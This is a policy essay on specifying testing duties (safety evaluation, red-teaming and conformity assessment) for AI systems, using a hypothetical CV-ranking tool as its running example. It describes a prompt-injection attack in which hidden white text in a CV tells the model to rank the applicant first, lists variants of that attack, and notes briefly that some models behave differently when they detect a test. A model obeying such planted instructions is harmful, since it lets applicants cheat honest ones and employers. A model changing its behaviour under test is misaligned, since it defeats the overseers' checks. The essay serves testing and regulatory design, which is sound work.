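# Red-teaming, safety evaluation and conformity assessment for AI systems: what regulators need to specify

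## What the three activities are and what makes a testing duty enforceable

Developers, outside testers and public authorities use safety evaluation, red-teaming and conformity assessment to judge whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system is acceptable to use. A safety evaluation is a planned measurement of what an AI model or system can do, or how often it behaves unsafely, under stated conditions. Red-teaming is a structured search for failures in which people or programs act as an adversary or a careless user would. Conformity assessment is a procedure for showing that something meets specified requirements. European law has long relied on it for machinery, medical devices and protective equipment, and the EU has now extended it to some AI systems.

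*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) concludes that evaluation duties are "widely imposed but rarely enforceable". It lists 136 provisions on evaluation and verification across sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions. Six are in binding law, and only two of those place an evaluation duty on the company that built the model: Article 55 of the EU's AI Act and Article 30 of South Korea's framework act. In most cases, the party being tested does the testing itself.

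Soft law explains a good part of that, but a binding duty can also fail if its wording is so open that nobody can show a company broke it. A regulator who writes "the provider shall test the system" leaves the provider to choose nearly everything that determines whether the test will find a problem.

### The example: a tool that ranks job applications

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applications. An employer uploads a job description and four hundred CVs, the software returns an ordered list, and a recruiter reads the top twenty. The company pays for access to another company's general-purpose language model and adds its own instructions, a program that extracts text from CV files, and a scoring scheme. Here "model" means the trained network, and "system" means the whole product, including the model.

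Article 3 of the EU's 2024 AI Act defines each party's role. A provider develops a system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. The model maker is therefore the provider of the model, and the tool company is the provider of the system. The tool company is also a "downstream provider" because its system integrates a model. The employer is a deployer. Employment is one of the Act's high-risk uses, but a July 2026 amendment delayed the start of the obligations for those uses, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

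One risk is that such a tool ranks equally qualified people differently by sex, ethnic origin, age or disability. This can happen without anyone intending it, and even if no CV states these characteristics, because names, schools and gaps in employment can hint at them. The pattern is visible only across many applications.

The other risk is deliberate manipulation. An applicant types a sentence in white text on a white background, telling the software to rank them first. The recruiter cannot see it, but the extraction program passes it to the model along with the company's instructions. Because the model receives both as text, it may follow the applicant's instruction instead of the company's. Security specialists call this prompt injection.

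### Measuring, searching and deciding

Unequal treatment has to be measured. An evaluator can prepare many pairs of CVs that differ only in the name, run them through the tool and compare how often each version reaches the top twenty. The result is a rate under stated conditions, and someone else can repeat the test.

El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, distinguish evaluation from risk assessment, though people often confuse the two. A risk assessment names possible harms in advance and sets out what an organisation will tolerate. An evaluation tests whether the failures happen, how often, and under which conditions. They also point out that an evaluation measures the prompt formats, settings and surrounding software as well as the model. That matters for the CV tool, because a reassuring score for the model alone may not apply to the product.

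The meaning of "evaluation" is not fully settled. El Filali and Bedar open their paper by quoting a definition that covers only tests that give early warning of a dangerous capability. If a regulator used that definition in a testing duty for hiring software, a CV-screening tool could meet the duty without anyone comparing how it treats different applicants.

Finding hidden instructions that work requires a search. Red-teamers would try white text, then tiny text, then an instruction in another language or inside a scanned reference letter, dropping what fails and building on what partly works. A success proves that the failure exists but not how often it occurs in ordinary use, because the testers chose attempts that were likely to work. A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret, because the product may be sound or the testers may not have tried hard enough. Red-teaming and evaluation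 also inform each other. Once a red-teamer has shown that white text works, an evaluator can plant it in several hundred CVs and measure how often it works.

Conformity assessment decides whether evidence of this kind meets a requirement. The fullest account for AI is technical report CEN/CLC/TR 17894, *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment* (2024), from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. It adopts the international definition of conformity assessment as a demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled, and notes that the outcome can be negative. A "specified requirement" is any need or expectation that someone has stated, in detail or in general terms. An assessor can therefore follow every procedure correctly and still issue a certificate that is as vague as the requirement behind it.

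Testing is also only one form of conformity assessment, alongside inspection, verification, validation and certification. The object assessed can be a product, a process, a management system or a person. TR 17894 reports that under the older European medical device directives, independent assessors expected makers of software devices to run a full quality assurance system. They reasoned that no one can test software exhaustively, so much of the assurance must come from how it is developed and monitored. That reasoning is sound and applies at least as strongly to AI. But a regulator who wants somebody to attack the CV tool has to ask for that, because a requirement for "conformity assessment" alone may lead only to a review of the company's processes and paperwork.

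### What "red-teaming" has meant

In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) trace red-teaming to a war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812. Blue pieces stood for Prussia and red for the enemy, which is where the "red" comes from. The practice continued in American Cold War simulations and in the National Security Agency's tests of classified computer systems in the 1980s. In their view, its purpose was always to challenge a plan's assumptions, including whether to go ahead with it. They criticise AI practice for narrowing this to finding flaws in finished models.

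Security professionals use a narrower definition, in which there is always an adversary and the target is an organisation. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines a *red team* as a group authorised to emulate an adversary's attack on an enterprise's security posture, to show what successful attacks do and which defences work.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 defined AI red-teaming much more broadly, as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system" (*Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Federal Register, 2023). Under the order, dedicated teams using adversarial methods "most often" do the work, so those methods are usual but not required. The flaws include discriminatory outputs and unforeseen behaviour as well as misuse. In the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's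 *AI Hacking in the White House's Executive Order*, Harley Geiger and Tanvi Chopra called this an umbrella term for potentially many kinds of test. It arguably covered penetration testing, automated scanning and bug bounties (payments to outsiders who report flaws), and they warned against conflating activities that use different methods.

The next administration revoked the order in January 2025, as Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026) note in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*. The order's definition has remained in use, and the working definition that Majumdar and colleagues offered six months later is close to a paraphrase of it.

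The EU AI Act treats red-teaming as one example of adversarial testing, whereas the American order treated adversarial methods as one way to red-team. Annex XI of the Act, on the documentation that model providers must keep, mentions "adversarial testing (e.g. red teaming)". Neither term is among the 68 defined in Article 3.

Standards bodies are working to close the gap. In April 2025, ISO/IEC, the joint programme of the two main international standards organisations, registered a technical specification on red-teaming whose scope begins with definitions and terminology (ISO/IEC, 2025). The proposed scope of a companion ISO/IEC document includes red-teaming among the methods for assessing the quality of text-generating systems, and counts safety as part of quality. Some policy documents give red-teaming a larger role and treat it as the whole of testing.

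Practitioners do not agree on what red-teaming is either. In *Organization Matters* (2025), an interview study, one red-teamer described simulating hackers to find bugs in networks, and another described guarding a generative system against harmful information. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), which proposes public red-teaming exercises, concedes that the discipline "lacks a coherent theoretical foundation", though it finds a common aim in covering the full range of harms a system might cause.

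If a law says only that the provider shall red-team the system before release, two makers of CV-ranking software could both truthfully claim to comply while leaving a main risk untested. The tool's main risks are discriminatory rankings and instructions hidden in CVs. One maker hires a security firm, which spends two weeks breaking into its servers and phishing its staff but never uploads a CV. That is red-teaming in the security sense, but it tests for neither risk. The other runs a script of name-swapped CVs to look for discriminatory rankings, which fits the 2023 American definition but doesn't test for hidden instructions.

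### Who checks whom

In a first-party assessment, the provider assesses its own product. In a second-party assessment, a customer does so, such as the employer before signing a contract. In a third-party assessment, the assessor is a body independent of both. The employer is often poorly placed to assess the system. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), a fairness audit of a public employment agency, recommends that public buyers demand documentation, operational data and evaluation results before deployment, because otherwise they may lack the information to govern a system that somebody else built. In the CV example, this problem arises twice, because the tool company is itself a customer of the model maker.

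Third-party assessors also need checking, so a national accreditation body attests that a laboratory, inspector or certifier is competent for a particular kind of assessment. TR 17894 describes this arrangement as five levels, with the rules for accreditation bodies at level 1, the rules for assessors and their methods in the middle levels, and the product and its requirements at level 5. An EU state can then designate an assessor as a notified body by notifying it under the relevant law, which gives it the legal role of carrying out third-party assessments required by that law.

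After a product reaches the market, a national market surveillance authority takes over. Under the European Union's Regulation 2019/1020, it checks whether products comply and takes measures when they do not. If the CV tool turned out to reject women at twice the rate of equally qualified men, this authority would ask to see the tests.

Harmonised standards are European standards, written at the European Commission's request, that turn the general requirements of an EU law into technical specifications. Once the EU's Official Journal cites such a standard, a provider that follows it gains a presumption of conformity, which means the law treats the requirements that the standard covers as met. The Commission says this shifts the burden of proof, so that public authorities have to disprove conformity. This is a great benefit to the tool company, but it makes precise drafting more important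 for the regulator, because a standard that itself asked only for "suitable testing" would protect every provider that had done something it considered suitable. Late standards were also among the reasons the European Union gave for amending the Act in 2026.

These rules establish who may assess a system and what legal effect the assessment has, but not what the assessors examine. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits of integrated AI systems, finds little guidance in the EU AI Act on where in a system to audit, who should take part and which qualities to evaluate. It contrasts this with the aerospace industry's highly structured audits.

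### Eight fields, and a phrase that leaves them blank

According to *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026), a robustness test must specify the system or component under assessment, its expected behaviour, the disturbances it will face, the procedure and the acceptance criteria. A legal duty to test must specify more, because an outsider has to be able to enforce it, perhaps years later and against an uncooperative company. Such a duty can be specified in eight fields: object, trigger, method, effort, pass mark, tester, record and consequence.

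A duty to carry out "appropriate adversarial testing" would allow disputes over the CV tool. The table gives one for each field.

| Field | What the duty has to settle | A dispute if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Whether testers examine the bare model or the system as customers use it | The tool company relies on the model maker's tests, which involved no CVs |
| Trigger | Which events call for a test | The model maker ships a new version in March; the last test dates from January |
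| Method | Which attacks or comparisons testers must include | Testers typed hostile questions into a chat window and uploaded no files |
| Effort | How much time, skill, tooling and how many attempts | Two employees spent an afternoon; the regulator had weeks in mind |
| Pass mark | Which result, with what uncertainty, is acceptable | Some attacks worked, and the company calls the number negligible |
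| Tester | Who does the work, and how independent they are | The engineers who wrote the filter also attacked it |
| Record | What the provider must keep and hand over | The file is a one-page summary with no attack texts and no version number |
| Consequence | What follows a failure, or a missing test | The company found the flaw, wrote it down and released the tool anyway |

"Adversarial" fills in a little of the method field, but it does some harm in this example. Unequal treatment involves no adversary, so a provider could read the phrase as covering only hidden instructions. A regulator who meant both risks would have to argue from something like the 2023 American definition, which is no longer in force even in the United States.

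A duty that requires a "low attack success rate" has no pass mark unless it specifies whether the rate is measured per attempt or per attacker. Suppose ten testers each plant hidden instructions in a hundred CVs, and four of the testers succeed once each. The success rate is 0.4% per attempt (four in a thousand) but 40% per attacker (four in ten). The per-attempt rate describes an applicant with a single try, while the per-attacker rate is closer to the position of someone who can get hold of the tool and practise on it first.

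Real legislation is somewhat more specific than the bare phrase. The closest wording in EU law is in Recital 114, part of the AI Act's explanatory preamble, which says that providers of the most capable general-purpose models should conduct and document adversarial testing, "as appropriate, through internal or independent external testing". This explicitly leaves open who does the testing. Article 55, the operative text, identifies the model as what must be tested, requires a record, and requires the method to follow "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The same clause doesn't specify how much testing is enough or what counts as a pass.

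Regulators have good reason to leave the method field open, but much weaker reason to leave the other fields open. El Filali and Bedar read the restraint of regulators in the EU and the United States as an acknowledgement that evaluation methods change quickly and depend on how each system is built, so a prescriptive rule would soon be obsolete. *Applied and Filtered* goes further and recommends regulating outcomes and accountability mechanisms instead of fixed evaluation procedures. However fast AI research moves, a rule can still require the provider to test the system it sells, keep the attack texts and hold back a release that fails. A rule about outcomes also needs a pass mark more than a rule about procedures does, because it specifies nothing except the outcome. Where a regulator does leave a field to the provider, the duty can at least require the provider to fill it in, with reasons,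 before the testing starts. The tool company would then have to record that it planned to use two employees for one afternoon while someone could still object.

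## Specifying a safety evaluation

A regulator who specifies the object and method of a testing duty is designing a measurement. Somebody has to choose the claim to test, the exact product, the tasks, the level of effort, the grader, the comparison and the form of the report, and a bad early choice can make the later ones pointless.

The main American guidance on these choices is a voluntary NIST draft, AI 800-2. It covers automated benchmark evaluations, in which a program gives a language model a fixed set of questions or tasks (a benchmark) and scores the answers without a person judging each one. NIST released the draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide for outside evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science,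 builds on this guidance and still cited the draft version in July. Nine countries and the European Union belong to the network.

### The claim and the object

The draft's first practice, 1.1, is to define the evaluation's objective. The International Network divides this into the reason for the evaluation and the "measurement construct", the specific ability or behaviour the test should measure. For example, evaluators could test whether a CV is as likely to reach the top twenty under a woman's name as under a man's, since "the CV tool is fair" is too vague to test.

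The network's guide uses hiring as an example. An employer may want high recall, so that the tool misses few strong candidates, or high precision, so that few weak ones get through. Neither number measures discrimination. Suppose 100 strong candidates apply across several vacancies, half of them women, and the tool picks out 90. Recall is 90% overall, but if the ten it missed are all women, recall is 100% for men and 80% for women.

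The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), an American civil rights group, tried out NIST's draft guidance by testing whether several language models steered homebuyers by race when recommending houses. NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), which seventeen other organisations also signed, reports that the highest-stakes decisions came at the start, in defining what to measure. Even a well-run evaluation can miss the most important harms if its objective leaves them out. The signatories asked NIST to name two such harms for sensitive uses such as employment, disparate treatment (different outputs for identical inputs across protected groups) and disparate impact (unequal outcomes across those groups).

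The claim must also state whether it concerns average or worst-case behaviour. A CV tool could treat men and women equally on average across all vacancies and still favour men for engineering jobs. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), NIST's draft notes that high-stakes risk assessments may focus on best- or worst-case behaviour.

Specifying what is being tested takes more than a model's name. The International Network tells evaluators to record the model's version, the company that hosts it, the prompt templates, and the settings that control randomness and the amount of reasoning. The host matters because two companies can serve the same model with materially different abilities. One may compress it to save memory or limit how much text it can process at once. If the model is given four hundred CVs, a lower limit could mean that it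 never processes the last few.

Evaluators must also decide whether to leave the filters on. They should leave the filters on to learn what customers will experience, but have to switch them off to learn what a model could do for someone who gets past its safeguards. The network asks evaluators to document and justify the choice, and a regulator can make it for them.

### Whether the tasks represent the harm

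Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure. Suppose the provider of the CV tool gives the underlying model a multiple-choice quiz with questions such as "Who is the better engineer, the man or the woman?", and the model always picks "cannot tell". The model gets a perfect score, but the quiz only measures how it answers blunt questions about stereotypes. The tool uses the model to rank CVs, and a model that passes the quiz could still rank women's CVs lower.

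External validity is whether results under test conditions carry over to real use. NIST acknowledges that evaluators sometimes generalise results beyond the test setting without justification, and it lists as an open research question how well tests before release predict risks afterwards. Some models behave differently when they detect a test, which makes it harder to infer how they will behave in real use.

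Problems with construct validity are common in published benchmarks. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025), a review by 29 experts of 445 language-model benchmarks from leading research conferences, found recurring weaknesses in how the benchmarks defined what they measured, chose tasks and scored results. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. The review covered research benchmarks rather than regulatory tests, so it doesn't show how often official evaluations have these problems. But the International Network expects most outside evaluators to start by surveying public benchmarks, so the same weaknesses could easily enter a compliance file.

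Practice 1.2 of NIST's draft covers the choice of benchmark. Under the network's version, evaluators should write down what each benchmark claims to measure, check how far that claim holds up, and read test items themselves where they can. They should also check for saturation and contamination, which make scores uninformative. A benchmark is saturated when the best models all score so highly that it no longer separates them. It is contaminated when a model has seen the questions or their format in training and so scores higher than it would on new questions. Keeping the questions private reduces the risk of contamination, so a regulator has a reason not to publish the exact CVs it will use.

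Past hiring decisions provide ready-made answers for testing the CV tool, but those answers may be biased. If recruiters favoured men, a tool that picked exactly the same people would get a perfect score. Answers used in this way are called "ground truth" labels, and ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025) notes that the term does not imply that the labels match reality.

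There may well be no ready-made benchmark for a hiring tool. NFHA concluded from its housing work that current benchmarks were not designed to detect the discrimination that AI can produce in regulated fields. A second NIST draft, AI 200-2, may therefore be more useful here than AI 800-2. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes AI 200-2 as giving organisations a four-stage method for building assessments around their own objectives. It doesn't supply the objectives, so a regulator who wants discrimination tested still has to name it as one.

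### Effort and settings

Elicitation is the work testers do to draw out a model's full ability. They might reword the instructions, give the model tools, or let it reason for longer or try several times. NIST's draft calls this performance optimisation.

When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it reported two scores for the model on the same 489 software-repair tasks from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. The model solved 63.7% of the tasks with a basic set-up, and 70.3% when Anthropic generated several attempts at each task, discarded those that broke existing tests and used a scoring model to pick the best of the rest. If a rule had set a limit of 65% on a test of some dangerous ability and the scores had differed in the same way, the provider could have decided whether the model passed by choosing the set-up.

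How much effort a provider is tempted to put into elicitation depends on the claim. If a high score would bring extra obligations, as with a test for help with cyberattacks, the provider gains from making little effort. It gains from making a lot of effort, perhaps more than any customer would, when a high score sells the product. Elicitation means drawing out ability to the level relevant to the claim, which, as the International Network points out, isn't always the upper limit. When testing the CV tool for unequal treatment, testers should use the production settings unchanged, because the relevant level is the one employers will get.

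Testers who adjust the set-up should not report results on the items they used to adjust it. The network calls doing so one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. If testers try thirty phrasings of an instruction and keep the one that scores best, part of its lead is luck that won't carry over to new items. The network suggests splitting the items into three separate sets as a starting point: two to five items for exploring the model's behaviour, about 70–80% for tuning, and 20–30% for the final result. With a very large collection of items, the tuning set can be a smaller share.

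The same test can give different results even when every setting is fixed. Some randomness remains when testers turn the randomness setting down to zero, for instance because of how the host batches requests. The Princeton University researchers tested agents, which are systems that use tools and take several steps on their own. They put 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and late 2025, through more than 500 benchmark runs, and ran each task five times. The same agent often got different results on the same task under identical conditions, and a trivial rewording of the instructions could also make an agent fail.

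They call the findings preliminary, and newer models may be more consistent. But their conclusion that repeat runs should be a basic requirement seems right for any duty that affects individuals. NIST's draft treats the number of runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, but an applicant gets only one run. If the tool ranks her twelfth on Monday and thirty-first on Tuesday, a test that runs each CV only once could miss the problem.

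### Who or what marks the answers

The cheapest grader is a program that checks for an exact answer. It works when the answer is fixed, such as a letter in a multiple-choice test or a name in a top-twenty list. Free text is harder to grade because two correct answers can share few words. El Filali and Bedar warn against automatic measures that count the overlap with a reference text, since these give high scores to similar wording whether or not the content is true.

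People can judge free text, and El Filali and Bedar rank expert judgement as the best form of human evaluation for specialised tasks, but it is slow and expensive. Crowds of ordinary users cost less, but they may prefer long or confident answers to accurate ones. Many evaluators therefore use a second language model as the grader, though the results then inherit that model's biases and blind spots. If the provider of the CV tool used a grader built on the same model as the tool to judge whether the tool's written reasons for rejecting people were discriminatory, the grader might accept reasoning that a regulator would object to.

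The International Network asks evaluators to check a model grader against human judgements on a representative sample. A regulator should ask for the level of agreement, both overall and for the answers that matter most. If people judged five of 100 answers discriminatory and the grader missed only those five, it would agree with people on 95% of the answers but detect none of the discrimination. Statistical methods can correct for some grader error, but only if someone has measured it.

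Exact scoring rules can fail as well. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu et al., 2025) reports that an agent that did nothing scored 38% on the airline tasks in τ-bench, a test of simulated customer service. Some customers in the test make requests that the agent should refuse. The correct result in those cases is an unchanged booking record, and an agent that sends empty replies leaves the record unchanged. Anyone can check for this kind of fault by submitting an agent that does nothing and seeing whether it scores above zero.

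The Princeton University researchers found wrong answer keys in the same benchmark. These errors especially distorted the measure of whether an agent can tell when it is likely to fail, because a confident, correct agent looked overconfident when the key marked it wrong. When the researchers used only tasks that someone had checked, almost every agent scored better on this measure.

Practice 2.4 of the NIST draft covers debugging, and reading the outputs seems to be the best way to do it. NFHA scored its housing test automatically, but manual checks of the raw data turned up invented content and faulty prompt templates. A testing duty can require someone to read a random sample of outputs and every output that the program could not score. This adds little to the cost of the test.

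### The comparison and the report

A score of 70% means little without a comparison. The simplest comparison is with an earlier version of the same system, which shows whether an update made things worse but not whether the earlier version was acceptable. A human baseline helps with that if it includes enough suitably skilled people. The provider of the CV tool might argue that recruiters discriminate more than its software does. A test in which recruiters rank the same CVs could support this claim, which would be a good argument for using the tool. But an applicant who lost her place because of her name has still been treated unequally, even if recruiters would have discriminated more.

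For dangerous abilities, evaluators usually want to know how much the AI adds to what people can already do. A model might answer questions about viruses very well and still give an amateur no more help than an internet search. Researchers test this by randomly assigning people to do a task with or without the AI, in what they call a human uplift study. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out in *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* that the name is a misnomer, because not every study finds that people do better with AI. The 16 practitioners they interviewed described difficulties at every stage. Researchers have to decide what the control group may use, participants differ in how well they use AI, and people's expectations can affect how they perform.

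The choice of control group matters most for a regulator. Many people now use AI every day, and a control group that may use last year's model will make this year's look less dangerous than a group with only a search engine would. NIST is working on guidance for these studies too. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced a first draft on 24 November, open for comment until 22 February 2027. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, a term that NIST now uses for advanced AI.)

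The last part of AI 800-2 covers analysis and reporting. Practice 3.1 is to analyze results statistically and state their uncertainty, including sampling error. Practice 3.2 is to share details and data. AI 800-2 recommends that evaluators consider reporting results for each test item as well as totals, and it describes releasing full transcripts as an emerging practice. Practice 3.3 is to qualify claims. "The tool is unbiased" is too broad, but "Version 4.2 showed no difference by sex larger than two percentage points, on English-language CVs for office jobs" would be acceptable. An employer hiring warehouse staff in Polish could see from the second claim that the test did not cover that use.

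The International Network adds that evaluators should keep complete logs of the model's outputs and the grader's decisions, and record the software version and every setting. It also regards preregistration as best practice: evaluators write down and approve their plan before they start. Requiring providers to file this plan first would make it much easier to catch one that ran six evaluations and reported only the best.

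### Testing across the life cycle

AI 800-2 describes how to run one kind of evaluation well. ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 covers which parts of a system to test and at what stage. ISO/IEC published it in November 2025 to apply an established series of software-testing standards, ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119, to AI. Testers first identify risks in the system and in its development and maintenance, then choose tests to suit those risks. The specification contains requirements, guidance and an example risk assessment.

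It distinguishes test levels, such as components, their integration and the whole system, and adds types of test that ordinary software doesn't need. Data-quality tests examine the datasets, labels and features (the measurable properties a model uses). Model tests examine performance and robustness. Other tests deal with concept drift, which occurs when the input data change over time and the model gets worse as a result.

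During development of the CV tool, data-quality tests would apply to the examples the company used to set its scoring scheme. Component tests would check whether the extraction program reads two-column CVs and accented names correctly. Before release, system tests would run whole files through the tool and check the resulting ranking. Once employers are using the tool, somebody has to watch for drift. For example, if applicants start writing their CVs with AI, the differences in style that the scoring scheme relied on may disappear. A one-off test before release would miss this, so a regulator who wants drift monitored has to specify that in the trigger field.

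None of this gives a regulator a pass mark for discrimination, and the risk-based approach leaves much to the provider's judgement. A provider that fails to list unequal treatment among its risks will not choose tests for it. A legal rule naming the risks a provider must consider would make the specification much stronger.

### From model to system, and back again

Tests by the model's supplier cannot find faults that arise elsewhere in the CV tool, even though the tool's provider may well want to rely on the results. Suppose the supplier has tested its model thoroughly for bias and found none. The provider then adds an instruction to "prefer candidates with continuous employment", and women who took time off to raise children drop down the list. Or the extraction program garbles names with accents, and the model marks those CVs down as careless.

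A bad result for a model does not prove that a system built on it is unsafe. The model may follow instructions hidden in white text, but a tool can block that attack by stripping invisible text before it reaches the model. A good result for the system is also weak evidence that the model is safe in other products. A CV-screening tool might pass every test because it removes names first, while another company's product uses the same model but leaves them in.

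Evaluators now test whole applications more often. NIST's ARIA programme examines how systems perform in varied real-world conditions. GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* reports that the programme's measures combine expert annotation with feedback from human testers. For a hiring tool, that could mean watching how recruiters use the tool's ranked list of candidates. If they read only the first ten names, a test of who reaches the top twenty misses part of the harm.

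The supplier's evidence is still useful because it can show the tool company where to look. The company should ask which exact version the supplier tested, what settings it used, whether the filters were on, how much elicitation the testers did and which kinds of input they left out. It needs to know whether anyone tested the model on documents from strangers, because CVs are documents of that kind. It should also ask for notice before the model changes, and for enough time with the old version to run both side by side. NFHA had a similar concern about grading models, because the whole evaluation stops working if a supplier withdraws one.

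Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires makers of general-purpose models to give downstream providers documentation on the model's capabilities and limitations. However, the Act's minimum list for this documentation, in Annex XII, does not include test results, so the tool company may have to get those by contract. A small firm has little bargaining power against a large model maker. Standard forms would help. MLex (2026) reported that NIST published draft templates in July 2026 for documenting models and datasets in a comparable way.

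### Object and method for the CV tool

For unequal treatment, a regulator could fill in the two fields like this:

The evaluation covers the version of the CV-ranking tool that employers will use, including its instructions, extraction program, scoring scheme and filters. The tool must call the same version of the model, from the same host and with the same settings, as in normal use. Testers prepare pairs of CVs that differ only in a sign of one protected trait, and upload them as files. They place each CV in turn in the same pile of other applications for the same vacancy, and run the ranking several times. A program records whether the CV reaches the top twenty, and counts it as outside the top twenty if the tool cannot read it or returns no rank. Testers report the difference between the two CVs' results for each trait and each type of job.

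The two versions of each CV go into the pile one at a time because together they would compete with each other, and the tool might treat them as duplicates. The rest of the pile has to stay the same because a CV's rank depends on the others. Many of the test CVs should fall near twentieth place, since changing the name won't affect whether an outstanding or hopeless candidate gets through. The rule on unreadable files stops a provider from leaving out failures that would lose a real applicant the job. The test doesn't need a model grader, which removes one source of dispute.

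In a hypothetical test, the testers use 600 pairs and run each version once to keep the arithmetic simple. Both versions reach the top twenty in 180 pairs, only the man's version does in 45, only the woman's does in 25, and neither does in 350. The success rate is 225 in 600 for men's names (37.5%) and 205 in 600 for women's (34.2%), a gap of 3.3 percentage points.

Testers should also submit some CVs twice without changing them. If 50 of 600 identical pairs get different results, much of the variation in results in the main test comes from the tool's inconsistency. That inconsistency should favour men and women about equally, so the imbalance between 45 and 25 is the evidence of discrimination.

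Names are imperfect proxies for traits such as sex because a first name can also suggest age or social class, so testers need several names for each group. Disability and age are even harder to test for, because a CV that mentions a disability or an earlier graduation date often differs in other ways too.

Matched pairs also cannot detect the instruction about continuous employment, because both versions of a CV contain the same career break and so drop by the same amount. To detect disparate impact, testers need a second set of applications, in which career breaks and other features are as common in each group as they are among real applicants. They can then compare how often equally qualified women and men reach the top twenty. A provider that defined "equally qualified" itself could remove the gap from the results by counting a career break as a lack of qualification. The regulator should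 therefore set the definition before the test, or at least require the provider to state and justify one.

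## Specifying a red-team exercise

Matched pairs of CVs can show whether the tool treats women and men differently, but not whether an applicant can trick it into ranking them higher. A regulator who requires a search for such tricks has to specify who carries it out, how hard they try and what happens to the results.

The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) divides an exercise into fifteen steps across three stages: planning, attack, and reporting and improvement. The institute, a government body, revised it in March 2025 after trying the method on a system that retrieves documents and passes them to a language model. The CV tool does something similar with applications.

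ISO/IEC is still preparing its technical specification on red-teaming, 42119-7. A joint group of the ISO/IEC committees on AI and on software engineering is responsible for the work, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN. According to the scope in ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7*, the specification will cover terminology, how to identify risks and attack routes, how to plan and carry out an exercise, how to document findings, and where red-teaming fits in a system's life cycle. It will apply to every type of AI system. The Japanese guide deals only with systems built on language models, so it can go into much more detail.

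The methods in 42119-7 are to follow the software-testing series ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 "as appropriate". Under that series, a test manager writes a plan, testers design the tests, prepare the environment, run the tests and report each incident, and the manager then writes a completion report. Most of this suits red-teaming. The main difference is that red-teamers design the next attack after seeing how the system responded to the last one, whereas software testers usually design their tests before running them. The series also distinguishes retesting, which checks that a repair worked, from regression testing, which checks that the repair broke nothing else, and a red-team exercise needs both.

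Neither document creates a duty that a regulator could enforce. The Japanese guide is advice, and the scope of 42119-7 covers only guidance and does not mention a minimum effort or a retest. The companion document on text-generating systems, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 8*, builds on 42119-7 and will contain requirements as well as guidance, so some of the red-teaming advice may become requirements there.

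### Scope, attackers and access

An exercise starts with a list of forbidden outcomes. For the CV tool, the list might include an applicant rising in the ranking without adding a qualification, or the tool revealing one applicant's details in its comments on another. The Japan AI Safety Institute wants the scenarios to cover seven subjects, including fairness, privacy and security. It suggests that attackers, developers and people who know the business develop the scenarios together and keep those with a high chance of success or a large impact.

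A list of attack prompts limits what a red team can find. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 22 practitioners who design and evaluate such collections, and concludes that the way practitioners think about risk leads them to overlook the context of use, the type of interaction and the particular user. If the provider of a CV-screening system buys a standard collection of attack prompts, it may get a long test that includes no CVs.

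The next decision is whom the team imitates. An ordinary user could be a recruiter who means no harm but writes "digital native" in a job description, which might push older applicants down the list. A skilled outsider could be an applicant, or a recruitment agency that earns a fee for each placement and can practise on behalf of hundreds of candidates. An insider could be an employee of the tool company who knows the scoring scheme and has a friend applying. Majumdar and colleagues report that most AI experts fail to consider insiders.

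These attackers know different things, so the testers need different access. In black-box testing, the testers know nothing about the system's internal workings; in white-box testing they have full information, and in grey-box testing they have some. The tool company can show testers its own instructions, extraction program and filters, but not the inside of a model it rents from another company. Black-box testing comes closest to an applicant's position, but it can waste a short exercise, because testers may spend a week guessing something a real attacker would have months to work out or could learn from an insider.

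A copy of the system is a better choice for testing than the live one, because planting CVs in a live vacancy could deprive real applicants of their places. However, the institute warns that results may differ from those in live use. The guide allows testers to relax some defences during an exercise. If they do, the report has to list which defences were relaxed so that readers can tell what the testers attacked.

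### Experts, competitions and programs

The Japanese guide recommends a core team of an attack planner and people who know the AI system, and advises adding experts from the field where customers will use the system. For the CV tool, the team needs at least one person who has experience attacking language-model systems and one recruiter. It also needs speakers of the languages in which people apply, since Majumdar and colleagues note that most testing is still limited to English. The team should be independent of the engineers who built the defences.

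Experts can adapt to what they see and follow an attack through the whole product. But *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) describes manual red-teaming as slow, expensive and inconsistent, and warns that people can miss whole types of attack.

Automated programs can run through a store of known attacks cheaply and repeat them exactly. They also report many false successes, so the Japan AI Safety Institute's guide recommends that experts check the results and then look for attacks specific to the system. AI agents can also write their own attacks when given a goal and a strategy. According to the guide, these agents are a supplement to experts and need a fair amount of tuning. Agents have become much more capable since March 2025, so human experts probably have a smaller advantage over them now.

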